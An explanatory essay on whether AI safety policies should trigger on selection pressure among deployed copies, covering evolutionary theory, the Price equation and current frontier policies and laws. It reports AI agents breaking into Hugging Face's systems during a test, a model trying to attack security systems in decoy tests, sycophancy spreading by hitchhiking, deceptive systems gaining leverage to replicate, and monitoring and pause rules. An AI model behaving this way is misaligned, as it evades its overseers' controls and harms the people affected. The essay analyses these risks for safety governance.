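# Should AI safety policies be triggered by selection pressure as well as model capability?

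## What would it mean to gate on selection pressure?

A frontier safety policy is a developer's published rules for when its most advanced AI models need stronger safeguards or must be held back. Most of these policies rely on tests of what a single model can do. Some biologists and AI researchers think this misses a danger that arises only after release. If many copies of a system vary and compete, and the ones that earn the most money, spread most easily or please users best are copied most, the population can come to behave in ways that no test of the original would reveal. These researchers want safeguards to depend on whether those conditions are present, as well as on what the model can do.

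Suppose a bank and a marketing firm use the same small language model, which is too weak to help anybody build a weapon or break into a network. The bank uses it on its website to answer questions about opening hours and lost cards. The model's instructions stay the same, and it keeps no memory between conversations. The marketing firm starts a thousand copies, gives each a payment account, and lets each one keep notes, rewrite its own instructions and write small tools. Every Friday, a script deletes the hundred copies that earned least and duplicates the hundred that earned most, along with their notes and tools.

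A capability test gives the same result for both, because the model is the same. But one of the thousand copies might find a trick that always puts it and its descendants ahead of the rest, such as making subscriptions very hard to cancel. If the trick survives copying, all thousand will have it after sixteen Fridays, even if nobody at the firm wanted it or knows about it.

A gate is a condition that someone must check before development or deployment continues, with safeguards to apply if the condition holds. A capability threshold is a level of ability in one model that triggers a gate, such as being able to give real help to a person making a weapon. The small model crosses no such threshold in current policies, so it is a weak system in both deployments. Selection pressure is anything in a system's environment that makes some variants last longer or leave more copies than others. At the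 marketing firm, it is mostly the Friday script. Gating on selection pressure would mean writing a condition that the marketing firm's deployment meets and the bank's does not.

### Lewontin's conditions

Whether those thousand copies would evolve, in the biologist's sense, depends on three conditions that the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970) set out in *The Units of Selection* as a summary of Darwin's argument. Individuals differ (variation), the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness), and offspring resemble their parents in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity). While all three hold, the population changes.

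Selection doesn't require genes. Lewontin noted that cultural inheritance would also work. It doesn't require scarcity either. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, the strain that divides faster still becomes the more common of the two.

One of Lewontin's examples involves RNA molecules rather than organisms. Sol Spiegelman and colleagues had used an enzyme to copy RNA in a test tube, and copying errors had produced a mutant resistant to a chemical that slows the copying. With the chemical present, the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the ordinary RNA every 4.1 minutes. Without it, both doubled every minute. If the two started in equal numbers and the ingredients didn't run out, an hour with the chemical would produce roughly 42,000 mutants for each ordinary molecule, while an hour without it would leave the numbers equal. Both tubes start with the same two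 kinds of molecule, so the difference in outcome comes from the chemical.

In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith found faults in the 1970 wording and pointed out that the trait has to be heritable, but fitness does not. If tall individuals have more offspring and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller, even if height no longer brings any advantage by then. Variation need not be random either, so an agent that deliberately rewrites its own instructions still supplies it. Deaths alone are only part of the process. If the marketing firm deleted its worst earners and copied nothing, the mix would shift, but no new generation would inherit anything.

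Counting how many copies each individual leaves can miss differences in how fast types multiply. Godfrey-Smith also describes a case in which two types each leave exactly two offspring, but one takes a day to do so and the other takes two. The fast type doubles every day and the slow type every two days, so after ten days a single fast ancestor has 1,024 descendants and a single slow one has 32.

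### What an AI system can inherit

Heritable variation means differences between systems that pass to their copies or successors. In animals, these differences are mostly in the DNA. In an AI system, they can be in the weights, which are the numbers set by training, or in adapters, which are small add-on sets of weights that change a model's behaviour with little computation. They can also be outside the model, in the prompt containing its standing instructions, the memory files from its earlier work, and its tools and code. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, count all of these except the base weights as heritable variation, and list rewards, benchmarks, engagement, market performance, survival and evasion as possible sources of selection. Testing only the weights would miss most of this variation, while testing the complete agent would capture it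 only as it was on the day of the test.

Copying can also happen in several ways. A user might duplicate a folder, a developer might build the next version on the last one, or an agent with access to a cloud account might start another instance of itself. Systems linked by copying or modification form a lineage. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection*, the philosopher David Hull held that what evolves under selection is usually a lineage rather than an individual. Rana and Singh likewise frame their whole proposal as the question "Can this system become a lineage?"

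Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, reads "copying" very loosely. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that some resemblance between one generation and the next is enough. Copying then includes a company imitating a rival's agent, or engineers training a new model from scratch but reusing the old architecture and data. On that reading, nearly every AI product on sale already meets Lewontin's conditions, so a gate based on them would do little to distinguish one product from another.

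The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development can meet the conditions for natural selection, but they regard these as a bare minimum that real populations meet to very different degrees. Populations differ in how faithfully traits are copied, in whether traits pass from parent to offspring or spread sideways (as when companies borrow each other's ideas), and in how far somebody with foresight steers the process. They argue that natural selection explains less when there is more sideways borrowing and deliberate redesign. They were responding to Hendrycks's forecast of selfish AI, but their point also applies to policy. Variation, heredity and differential copying occur together too commonly for their mere presence to be a useful trigger, so a workable threshold would have to measure how much of each a deployment has.

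### Learning, selection and interaction

Selection changes the make-up of a population, and it can do so even if no individual in it changes. Learning changes a single system, though people often say that an AI system "evolves" when they mean that it learns. If the bank let its assistant adjust to customers' complaints, the assistant would change, but with only one version in use there would be nothing to select among.

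The distinction is less clear inside a neural network. *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* (2025) describes gradient descent, the standard training method, as a kind of variation and selection, in which weight patterns that reduce error grow stronger and others weaken. That may well be right, but this selection happens within one system and is finished before the final model is tested, so the test covers its result, while selection among deployed systems continues after the test.

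The two processes combine once a system passes on what it has learned, as the marketing firm's copies do with their notes. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) model the difference mathematically. In their "Darwinian" case, each lineage's behaviour is fixed and only the lineages' proportions change, so adaptation can take arbitrarily long if the well-adapted type starts rare. In the "Lamarckian" case, individuals also learn, and their offspring inherit the improvement. In the "agent-directed" case, a system also generates variants of itself, evaluates them and keeps the best.

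Lo and Zhao simulated a stylised population and measured how many generations it needed, after a change in its environment, to recover 99% of the growth it was losing through outdated behaviour. Recovery took 223 generations when inherited learning closed 1% of the remaining gap per generation, and 22 when it closed 10%. When agents could also try out variants of themselves, recovery took 6.2 generations with one variant per generation and 4.1 with five. These results are not forecasts for real agents, but they show why it matters whether notes and prompts are passed on when an agent is copied.

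Interaction can change what agents do without any learning or selection. If two shops' pricing bots each set their price one per cent above the other's, prices will climb until somebody notices, though neither bot has learned anything and no one has copied either of them. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) list selection pressures separately from network effects, where a small change in a few agents alters the behaviour of the whole group, and from destabilising dynamics such as feedback loops. They also observe that developers build and test today's systems in isolation, which is a gap for all of these risks.

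Deployment dynamics is a wider term for how a deployed population changes over time through copying, updating, interaction and competition. A threshold on deployment dynamics might stop the two pricing bots, which a threshold on selection pressure alone would let through, but it would require defining and measuring much more.

### Three loops and two settings

AI systems can come under selection in several ways. One is a replication loop, in which systems make copies that can make further copies. This takes very little ability. Richards (2026), in *Co-evolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, filled a simulated world with random 32-byte programs, let them mutate and interact in pairs, and found that self-copying programs arose without anyone writing one. Programs that solved an algebra problem correctly got more chances to interact, and the ability to solve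 such problems evolved alongside the copying. But replication does not guarantee evolution. Boudry and Friederich class most computer viruses as a marginal case because the viruses spread at different rates but have no source of new variation.

In a reward loop, scores, ratings or engagement determine which behaviour or version stays. A company runs a small reward loop when it tests two versions of a chatbot side by side and keeps the one with more thumbs-up. In a market loop, income or market share determines which systems stay in use and multiply. The marketing firm runs a market loop. If its agents could use their earnings to rent servers and install themselves there, it would also have a replication loop.

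Who controls the selection also matters. *Evolvable AI* (2026), by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, distinguishes "breeder" from "ecosystem" scenarios. In breeder scenarios, humans set the criteria and decide what to copy, while in ecosystem scenarios, selection arises from an open environment without a human deciding.

Computer science has had both for decades. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm is a breeder setting, in which a programmer generates random candidate solutions, scores them against a goal, keeps the best, varies them and repeats. *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence* (2021) calls this artificial selection and contrasts it with programs that copy themselves and survive or die out as a result. The ecologist Tom Ray's Tierra used the second kind of selection. Its programs copied themselves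 with occasional errors and competed for memory and processor time. Shorter programs that copied faster came first, according to *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems*, then parasites that depended on other programs to reproduce, and then parasites of those parasites, although no one had set parasitism as a goal.

Boudry and Friederich draw much the same line between "domesticated" and "feral", based on who controls reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by that test, since most choose their own mates. Present-day AI development falls on the domesticated side. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* gives the example of developers who put system prompts, user prompts and whole models through repeated rounds of variation and selection, using benchmarks that humans define. Domesticated AI can still be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army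 could select AI systems for how well they kill.

The marketing firm falls between the two settings. Its staff wrote the Friday script and can stop it, so humans control the copying. But their only criterion is income, so customers effectively choose which copies are kept, and no one reads the notes that pass from copy to copy. A setting can also change. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that deceptive systems could gain leverage over people and use it to gain the ability to replicate with heritable variation, which would turn a breeder setting into an ecosystem.

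### Three possible answers

One option is to replace capability thresholds with triggers based on selection pressure. A developer would then apply safeguards according to how a system varies, copies and competes, regardless of what any single model can do.

Another option is to add a second trigger. Capability thresholds would stay as they are, but a deployment with enough selection pressure would need safeguards even if its model had passed every capability test. Rana and Singh take this position and want an "evolvability risk assessment" added to the existing checks, which they say remain necessary.

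The last option is to combine capability and selection pressure in one risk estimate. Assessors would judge how much harm one copy could do, how many copies there might be and how fast their behaviour could shift, then set safeguards based on the overall estimate.

For many systems these answers would lead to the same decision. The table shows where they part.

| System | Replace | Add a second trigger | Combine |
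|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's fixed assistant | No gate | No gate | No gate |
| The marketing firm's thousand copies | Gate | Gate | Depends on the estimate |
| A model able to help make weapons, in one fixed copy | No gate | Gate | Depends on the estimate |
| A model just under the capability threshold, in a deployment just under the selection threshold | No gate | No gate | Possibly a gate |

Replacing the capability trigger makes sense only if capability alone is a poor guide to danger, which the third row tests. The choice between adding a second trigger and using a combined estimate depends more on the bottom row. Two separate triggers are simpler to check, but they miss a system that falls just short of both thresholds. A combined estimate can catch that system if someone can measure weapons knowledge and copying rates on the same scale.

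## What triggers frontier safety policies today?

Twelve companies had published frontier safety policies by March 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The first element METR describes is capability thresholds, which often cover helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks and automating AI research. The marketing firm's small model can do none of these. Other parts of the policies, or the laws that now exist alongside them, may or may not apply to the firm's thousand copies of the model, depending on what each one measures.

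### Compute, capability and risk

Frontier safety policies can use three main quantities as triggers: the amount of computation used to train a model, what the model can do, and how much harm it is likely to cause.

Compute is the easiest trigger to check, because a developer knows the figure before anyone has used the model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and California's SB 53 applies above 10^26. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each word fragment in the training text, so a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion word fragments needs about 7 × 10^23, roughly a fourteenth of the EU figure. This total covers only training, so it stays the same even if a thousand copies of the model are running.

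Risk matters most, but it is hard to estimate. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung give the example of a rule that a model must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. To apply it, a company would have to estimate how many criminals would try, how many would choose this model over another, and how far they would have got without it. Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds but too unreliable to decide cases. They advise companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then to rely mainly on the capability thresholds.

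Developers have mostly tied their safety policies to model capability, which they can test in a laboratory before release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) makes measurability one of the conditions for tracking a danger. But testing has become harder as models have improved. Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that its Claude Opus 4.6 model didn't cross the threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

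Every capability threshold is based on a risk estimate, which includes a guess about how people will use the model. If people use it in a way nobody expected, the estimate can be wrong even when the test result is accurate.

### Trigger, test and consequence

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the latest version on 2 December. It has four thresholds:

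- a model that significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons
- a model that can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon of this kind
- systems with enough trust, access and autonomy that they could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic results later
- systems that can automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams, for which Anthropic currently evaluates only AI research

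None of them is about cyberattacks.

To judge whether a model has crossed a threshold, Anthropic wants "analysis and arguments making a strong case for safety" rather than a set of tests specified in advance. Crossing the first weapons threshold calls for classifiers that block dangerous requests, access controls, bug bounties and protection against theft of the weights. Crossing the research threshold calls for much more, including logs of all critical AI development work and an outside review of Anthropic's published risk assessment.

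These consequences are weaker than they used to be. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The current version separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow the industry recommendations if competitors don't. Anthropic says it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks it should.

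OpenAI tracks three categories of capability, each with a "High" and a "Critical" threshold: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at "High" significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at "Critical" creates a new route to such harm. OpenAI first runs automated tests with pass marks set in advance. If the results are unclear, it can bring in experts to attack the model or run laboratory studies. An internal Safety Advisory Group then makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides.

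At High, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys the model. At Critical, it must also have them during development, and must halt development until it has specified which safeguards would be adequate. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates to 2023 according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* sets levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and machine-learning research, and takes a more tentative approach to models that might undermine human control. The company's early-warning tests should alert it before a model reaches a level. Once a model reaches one, DeepMind tightens security around the weights. Before general release, it also reviews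 a safety case, which is a structured argument that the risk is acceptable.

Even the manipulation level would not cover the marketing firm. It concerns one model's ability to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, and a model doesn't need that ability to make a subscription hard to cancel.

### Astra crosses a threshold

OpenAI's model Astra set off a capability trigger. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

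OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the tests that followed. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public benchmark in which a model must write working attacks for known flaws. Since a model may have seen the answers to a public benchmark in training, OpenAI built a second benchmark from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had known about. Experts then had it attack a hardened browser and operating system. It built one attack that broke out of the browser and ran commands on the underlying computer, and another that gave an ordinary user account full control.

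On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, the first model to reach that level. In the same announcement, OpenAI said Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release. These included better refusals (Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol), monitoring that can stop a task midway, and restricted access to the most advanced cyber abilities.

OpenAI imposed several partial halts, most of which began before the designation. After AI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused certain frontier training for two weeks. It kept a large run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold until 28 August, while smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls. By the time OpenAI formally declared the threshold crossed, it had already restarted the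 large run and judged the safeguards good enough.

The measurement went well. The threshold was written down beforehand, the tests were directly relevant to it, and OpenAI reached a conclusion in under four weeks. No comparable threshold or tests exist yet for a trigger based on selection pressure.

Astra had no part in the Hugging Face incident, and no model had the Critical designation at the time. OpenAI later recreated the situation with decoy targets to see whether a model facing very hard tasks would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the work. With production safeguards off, Sol, which was only at High, tried in 56% of tests, and Astra tried in none. Astra is the more capable model, but its training had stressed staying within limits, and OpenAI had based the test on the incident. The decoy test ranks the two models in the opposite order from a capability threshold,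 which is a good reason not to treat capability as a stand-in for behaviour, even in a single model.

### What became of autonomous replication

All three companies once treated replication almost as a separate trigger. Before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI had outside testers check it for self-replication, as well as weapons, cyber and tool-use risks. OpenAI later put replication in a category called Model Autonomy.

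In its 2025 framework, OpenAI split that category. It made self-improvement one of three tracked capabilities and moved "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation" to a list of research topics, saying the threat models were not mature enough. It defines autonomous replication and adaptation as the ability to survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit illegal acts that together cause severe harm, without relying on any capability OpenAI already tracks. The only response it lists is that replication might become a tracked category.

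Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, counted early signs of autonomous replication among the things that would move a model to a stricter safety level. In version 2.0, of October 2024, Anthropic replaced the replication threshold with a "checkpoint" for general autonomy, based on software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Reaching the checkpoint meant more testing and faster preparation, but no automatic move to stricter safeguards. Version 2.0 also added a threshold for AI research. Some accounts say that version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), released in February 2026, removed the replication threshold. The threshold table in version 3.0 has no row for replication, and version 3.4 hasn't restored one, but version 2.0 had already replaced the threshold.

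Google DeepMind's first framework (May 2024) included an autonomy level for a model that could acquire resources by itself and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware. The second framework (February 2025) dropped that level and instead addressed models that might deceive their overseers.

In each case, the company replaced its replication threshold with one for automating AI research or for deception. This is understandable because a model that can automate AI research would change the world whether or not it copied itself, and a company can measure research skill on its own staff's work. But the old thresholds tested only a model's ability to replicate, so even they would have missed a weak system that relies on a scheduled script to copy it.

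Restoring replication as a tracked category, or adding selection, would require meeting OpenAI's five criteria. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A population that drifts towards sharp business practices over sixteen weeks fails on severity and, as long as somebody can still delete the copies, on the last criterion too. Whether a worse population could meet all five is an empirical question. The criteria show that OpenAI designed its framework for sudden or irreversible harm, whereas selection usually works gradually.

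### Where deployment already counts

The triggers in these policies can depend on how a model is used as well as on what it can do. The first column of Anthropic's table is headed "Capability or usage threshold", and the sabotage row includes a usage condition. It requires only "moderate capacity" for autonomous action and subterfuge, but people must also rely heavily on the systems and give them extensive access to sensitive assets. Two copies of the same model could therefore fall on opposite sides of the threshold because of where they are used.

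That row also comes close to covering inheritance. Anthropic's main near-term worry is AI that its developers use internally, which might influence how they train and deploy its successors and so pass on a trait. But Anthropic has in mind a saboteur, a model that would act on a goal it already has. Selection could pass a trait from one generation to the next without any model aiming to do so.

Anthropic's regular risk reports continue the assessment after release. Version 3.0 required one every three to six months, covering all publicly deployed models and any internal ones that add significant risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, treats internal and external use separately and argues that catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment is less likely in external use. Such a report would be a good place to describe how deployed systems change over time,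 if Anthropic chose to collect the data.

OpenAI's framework can also require a new review when the company significantly changes how it deploys an existing model, such as by allowing customers to fine-tune it or releasing the weights. But this applies only if the deployment has a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold. The marketing firm's model has no such chance, regardless of how many copies the firm runs or what those copies write in their notes.

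A footnote widens the gap. If OpenAI has found a model to be below High, versions it distils, fine-tunes or compresses from that model ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to suspect a significant jump in capability. This is sensible for capability, since small modifications seldom give a weak model expert-level knowledge of weapons. But in a lineage under selection, descendants inherit their ancestor's clearance even though their traits may have changed a good deal.

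Since the summer of 2026, OpenAI has also used rules that combine a capability with a condition of use. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out when OpenAI's newest monitoring system must run. For models at least as capable as Sol, it must run during all reinforcement learning and evaluation that involves tools. For Astra, it must run whenever the model is used with tools. Automated detectors read the model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to more thorough systems. If one of these systems finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that it's a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

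This rule applies only to strong models with tools, so it is a small working example of a trigger that includes a deployment condition. OpenAI says that its rewritten framework will better reflect the environments in which models operate. By late September, OpenAI was arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Under that proposal, the training run itself triggers the requirement, whatever the model's test scores. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* arranged its safeguards by stage, from research to internal and then external deployment.

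Two existing thresholds depend partly on how fast AI improves. A doubling in the rate of AI progress can meet Anthropic's research threshold if automated research is a plausible cause. For example, if better algorithms and more computing power normally multiply effective training scale by 9 in a year, two years' worth of progress in one year would multiply it by 9 × 9, or 81. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement includes a model that brings about a generation's improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

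Establishing either of these requires tracking a lineage, a series of models each built with help from the last, rather than testing a single model before release. Developers have therefore already accepted that a trigger can depend on how a line of systems changes over time. So far they apply this only to growth in ability inside their own laboratories, not to customers' copies or to changes in behaviour at constant ability.

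### The European and American rules

European law gives deployment more weight. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can designate a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk even if its training compute is below 10^25 operations. Under Annex XIII, the Commission should consider the model's size, training data, compute and test results, as well as its autonomy, the tools it can use and its reach. The Act presumes a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. The Commission should also consider the number of registered end-users.

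In principle, a fairly weak model could therefore attract extra duties because it is widely used. But counting customers is a poor way to find populations that evolve, because the marketing firm with its thousand competing copies counts as one business user, just as the bank does.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary July 2025 guide to complying with the Act, has a much longer list in its safety and security chapter. It sorts the sources of systemic risk into what a model can do, what it tends to do (its propensities), and what its surroundings allow it to do (its affordances). The capabilities include self-replication, and the propensities include colluding with other AI systems. Affordances and related factors include access to tools, the ability to run many instances in parallel, the level of human oversight, the number of users, and interactions with other AI systems.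 The Code also suggests that developers schedule lighter tests at trigger points, and mentions user access and affordances as possible ways to define those points.

That list includes nearly every element of the marketing firm's deployment, but it leaves out selection, the process that connects them. A developer could honestly work through the whole list without asking what its customers' systems were being selected for. The Code also requires companies to set tiers for acceptable risk and to define them by capabilities, while letting them add propensities or risk estimates.

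The American laws are narrower. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to models above its compute threshold and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue of more than $500 million. These developers must assess the risk from using their models internally and publish a framework explaining, among other things, how they decide whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for the California and EU rules because its own framework doesn't depend on legal compute thresholds.

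SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a material contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, "from a single incident". The model must also have given expert-level help with weapons, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. The single-incident requirement could exclude harm spread across many copies of a model. Suppose a hundred thousand copies of a sales agent inherit the same trick and each cheats customers out of $20,000. The total is $2 billion, but a lawyer could fairly argue that this is a hundred thousand small incidents. Even if a court treated it as one incident, the law would not cover the copies if the underlying model took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

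New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state agreed to amend it along the lines of California's SB 53, so the two laws have much the same scope and definition of catastrophe. They differ most clearly in their deadlines for reporting safety incidents, which are 72 hours in New York and usually 15 days in California. Incident reports could reveal a problem in a population of AI systems, but only after one of those systems had done something serious enough to report.

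The table compares what each instrument measures.

| Instrument | Main trigger | Deployment conditions that count | Copying, inheritance or selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Capability, or reliance and access in the sabotage row | Access to sensitive assets, internal use | No replication or selection threshold; possible influence on successor models |
| OpenAI, 2025 framework | Capability, at High or Critical | Major changes such as fine-tuning or release of weights | Replication is a research topic; no selection |
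| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Capability | Large-scale internal use, for research capabilities | None since the replication level was dropped |
| EU AI Act | Compute or Commission designation | Users, autonomy, tools | No trigger for any of the three |
| EU Code of Practice | Systemic-risk status under the Act | Tools, parallel instances, oversight, users, interactions | Self-replication as a capability; no inheritance or selection |
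| California's SB 53 | Compute, with more duties above a revenue limit | Internal use | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | Much the same as SB 53 | None |

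## How can a population become unsafe when each member passes its tests?

A change in the mix of copies at the marketing firm would not trigger any of these rules. To see why the mix matters, suppose the firm sets two limits of its own. No copy may misbehave, for instance by hiding the cancel button, in more than 25% of its tasks, and the average rate across all copies must stay below 5%.

Of the thousand copies, 99% are variant A, which misbehaves in 1% of tasks, and 1% are variant B, which misbehaves in 20%. Every copy is within the individual limit. The average rate is 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 20%, or about 1.2%, so the population is within its limit too.

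But B earns more, and each B leaves 1.5 copies for every copy an A leaves. The population starts with one B for every 99 As. Each generation (here, each Friday) multiplies that ratio by 1.5, so after n generations there are 1.5^n Bs for every 99 As.

| Generation | Share of B | Average misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| 5 | 7.1% | 2.4% |
| 8 | 20.6% | 4.9% |
| 9 | 28.0% | 6.3% |
| 10 | 36.8% | 8.0% |
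| 15 | 81.6% | 16.5% |
| 20 | 97.1% | 19.5% |

The average passes 5% in generation 9 and reaches 8% in generation 10, even though no copy has changed its behaviour and each would still pass the individual test. If A and B can do the same things and differ only in what they tend to do, a capability test would give the same result in every generation. Hammond and colleagues similarly distinguish selection for undesirable dispositions from selection for undesirable capabilities.

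A stricter individual limit is worth having, but the tests have to catch rare variants reliably. If the firm held every copy to 5%, B would fail on the first day, and selection among fixed variants could never push the average above 5%, because an average can't be higher than its highest member. But if the firm tests 50 of its thousand copies at random, it will miss all ten Bs about 60% of the time. If it tests every copy on ten tasks, a B will get through without slipping about one time in nine. If one B gets through and bad luck doesn't wipe it out early, the breach will still come, at generation 14 instead of generation 9. Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, proves more generally that certifying individuals doesn't necessarily certify the population.

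### The Price equation

The American scientist George Price found a formula in 1970 that splits any such change into two parts. In the form that Gardner (2020) gives in *Price's equation made clear*, it reads:

change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

Here z is the value of some trait in one parent, such as its rate of misbehaviour. The parent's relative fitness, w, is its number of offspring divided by the average number, so w averages 1. Δz is the difference between the parent's trait and the average trait of its offspring. E is the average over all parents, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when parents with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring.

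The covariance is the selection term. On the first Friday, the average number of offspring is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1.5 = 1.005, so A's relative fitness is 0.995 and B's is 1.493. Weighting each variant's misbehaviour by its share and relative fitness gives 0.985% for A and 0.299% for B, a total of 1.284%. The old average was 1.190%, so selection raises average misbehaviour by 0.094 percentage points.

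Gardner also writes this term as a slope (how steeply fitness rises with the trait) times a variance (how much the trait varies). At first nearly every copy is an A, so the trait varies little and the average rises slowly. The average rises fastest when the two variants are about equally common, gaining 1.9 points between generations 11 and 12. Someone who watched only the average would have seen little to worry about in the first month.

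The selection term doesn't require misbehaviour to be the reason for B's success. B might earn more because its notes contain a better opening line for emails, with the advice about cancel buttons in the same file. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) study this effect in reinforcement learning, treating a model's possible answers as the population. In a toy system with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, they rewarded answers for quality alone. A second trait that didn't affect the reward became more common when it tended to accompany high quality and less common when it tended to accompany poor quality.

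Soubki and colleagues then trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt contained a suggested answer, which was right between 10% and 90% of the time depending on the run, and the reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was correct. They measured sycophancy by how far a wrong suggestion swayed the model on 512 other questions. The changes in sycophancy they calculated from the covariance closely matched those they measured directly. This is good evidence that people can measure the selection term in a language model, but the selection ends with training, so the experiment doesn't show whether deployed copies evolve.

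The equation's second part, the transmission term, covers imperfect inheritance. Suppose all thousand copies start at 1% misbehaviour and earn the same, but each rewrites its notes before the script duplicates them, which adds half a percentage point of misbehaviour on average. The covariance is zero because the copies earn the same, but the average still rises by half a point every Friday and passes 5% in generation 9, as before. Even a perfect test of every copy at launch would find nothing wrong, because the bad variants do not exist yet.

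Imperfect inheritance can also protect a population. If a tenth of B's offspring lose the trick and turn into As, B levels off at 70% of the population and the average at 14.3%. If more than a third lose it, B's advantage of 1.5 can't make up for the losses, and B dwindles. The outcome therefore depends as much on how accurately the script copies the notes as on how much the trick helps B reproduce.

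### What the equation leaves out

The Price equation follows from the definitions of its terms, so it holds for any population in which each offspring can be matched to a parent, but it predicts nothing. Some critics have compared it to a footballer explaining that a team wins by scoring more goals than its opponents. Gardner replies that this is exactly what a child learning the game needs to know, and values the equation mainly as a general definition of selection.

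To forecast the next generation, we need the next covariance, which may differ from the current one. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* calls this the "dynamical insufficiency" problem. The table above looks like a forecast only because it assumes that B's advantage stays at 1.5, that both variants copy perfectly and that the population is large enough for random variation to average out.

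Each of these assumptions could fail at the marketing firm. Customers might learn to recognise the trick and demand refunds, which would shrink B's advantage as B became more common. A rival trick might appear. Software companies also routinely replace a whole population overnight, which biologists seldom have to consider. If the firm reinstalled the original thousand copies every fourth Friday, the average would never rise above 1.9%.

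The average rate of misbehavior can also stay the same while the worst copies of a model become more common. Suppose some copies never misbehave, an equal number misbehave in 40% of tasks, and the rest do so in 20%. If the first two groups grow equally fast while the third shrinks, the average stays at 20% even though a larger share of copies misbehave in 40% of tasks. If only those copies can cause a particular harm, the firm should track their share of the population instead of the average.

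Ordinary evolutionary models fit even less well when AI systems design their own successors. Mutations in DNA are mostly small, random and roughly reversible, whereas a redesigned AI may have little in common with its parent. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) therefore models evolution as one-way movement along a branching tree of programs. Each program proposes its successors, and its fitness is the amount of computing power that humans allocate to its descendants.

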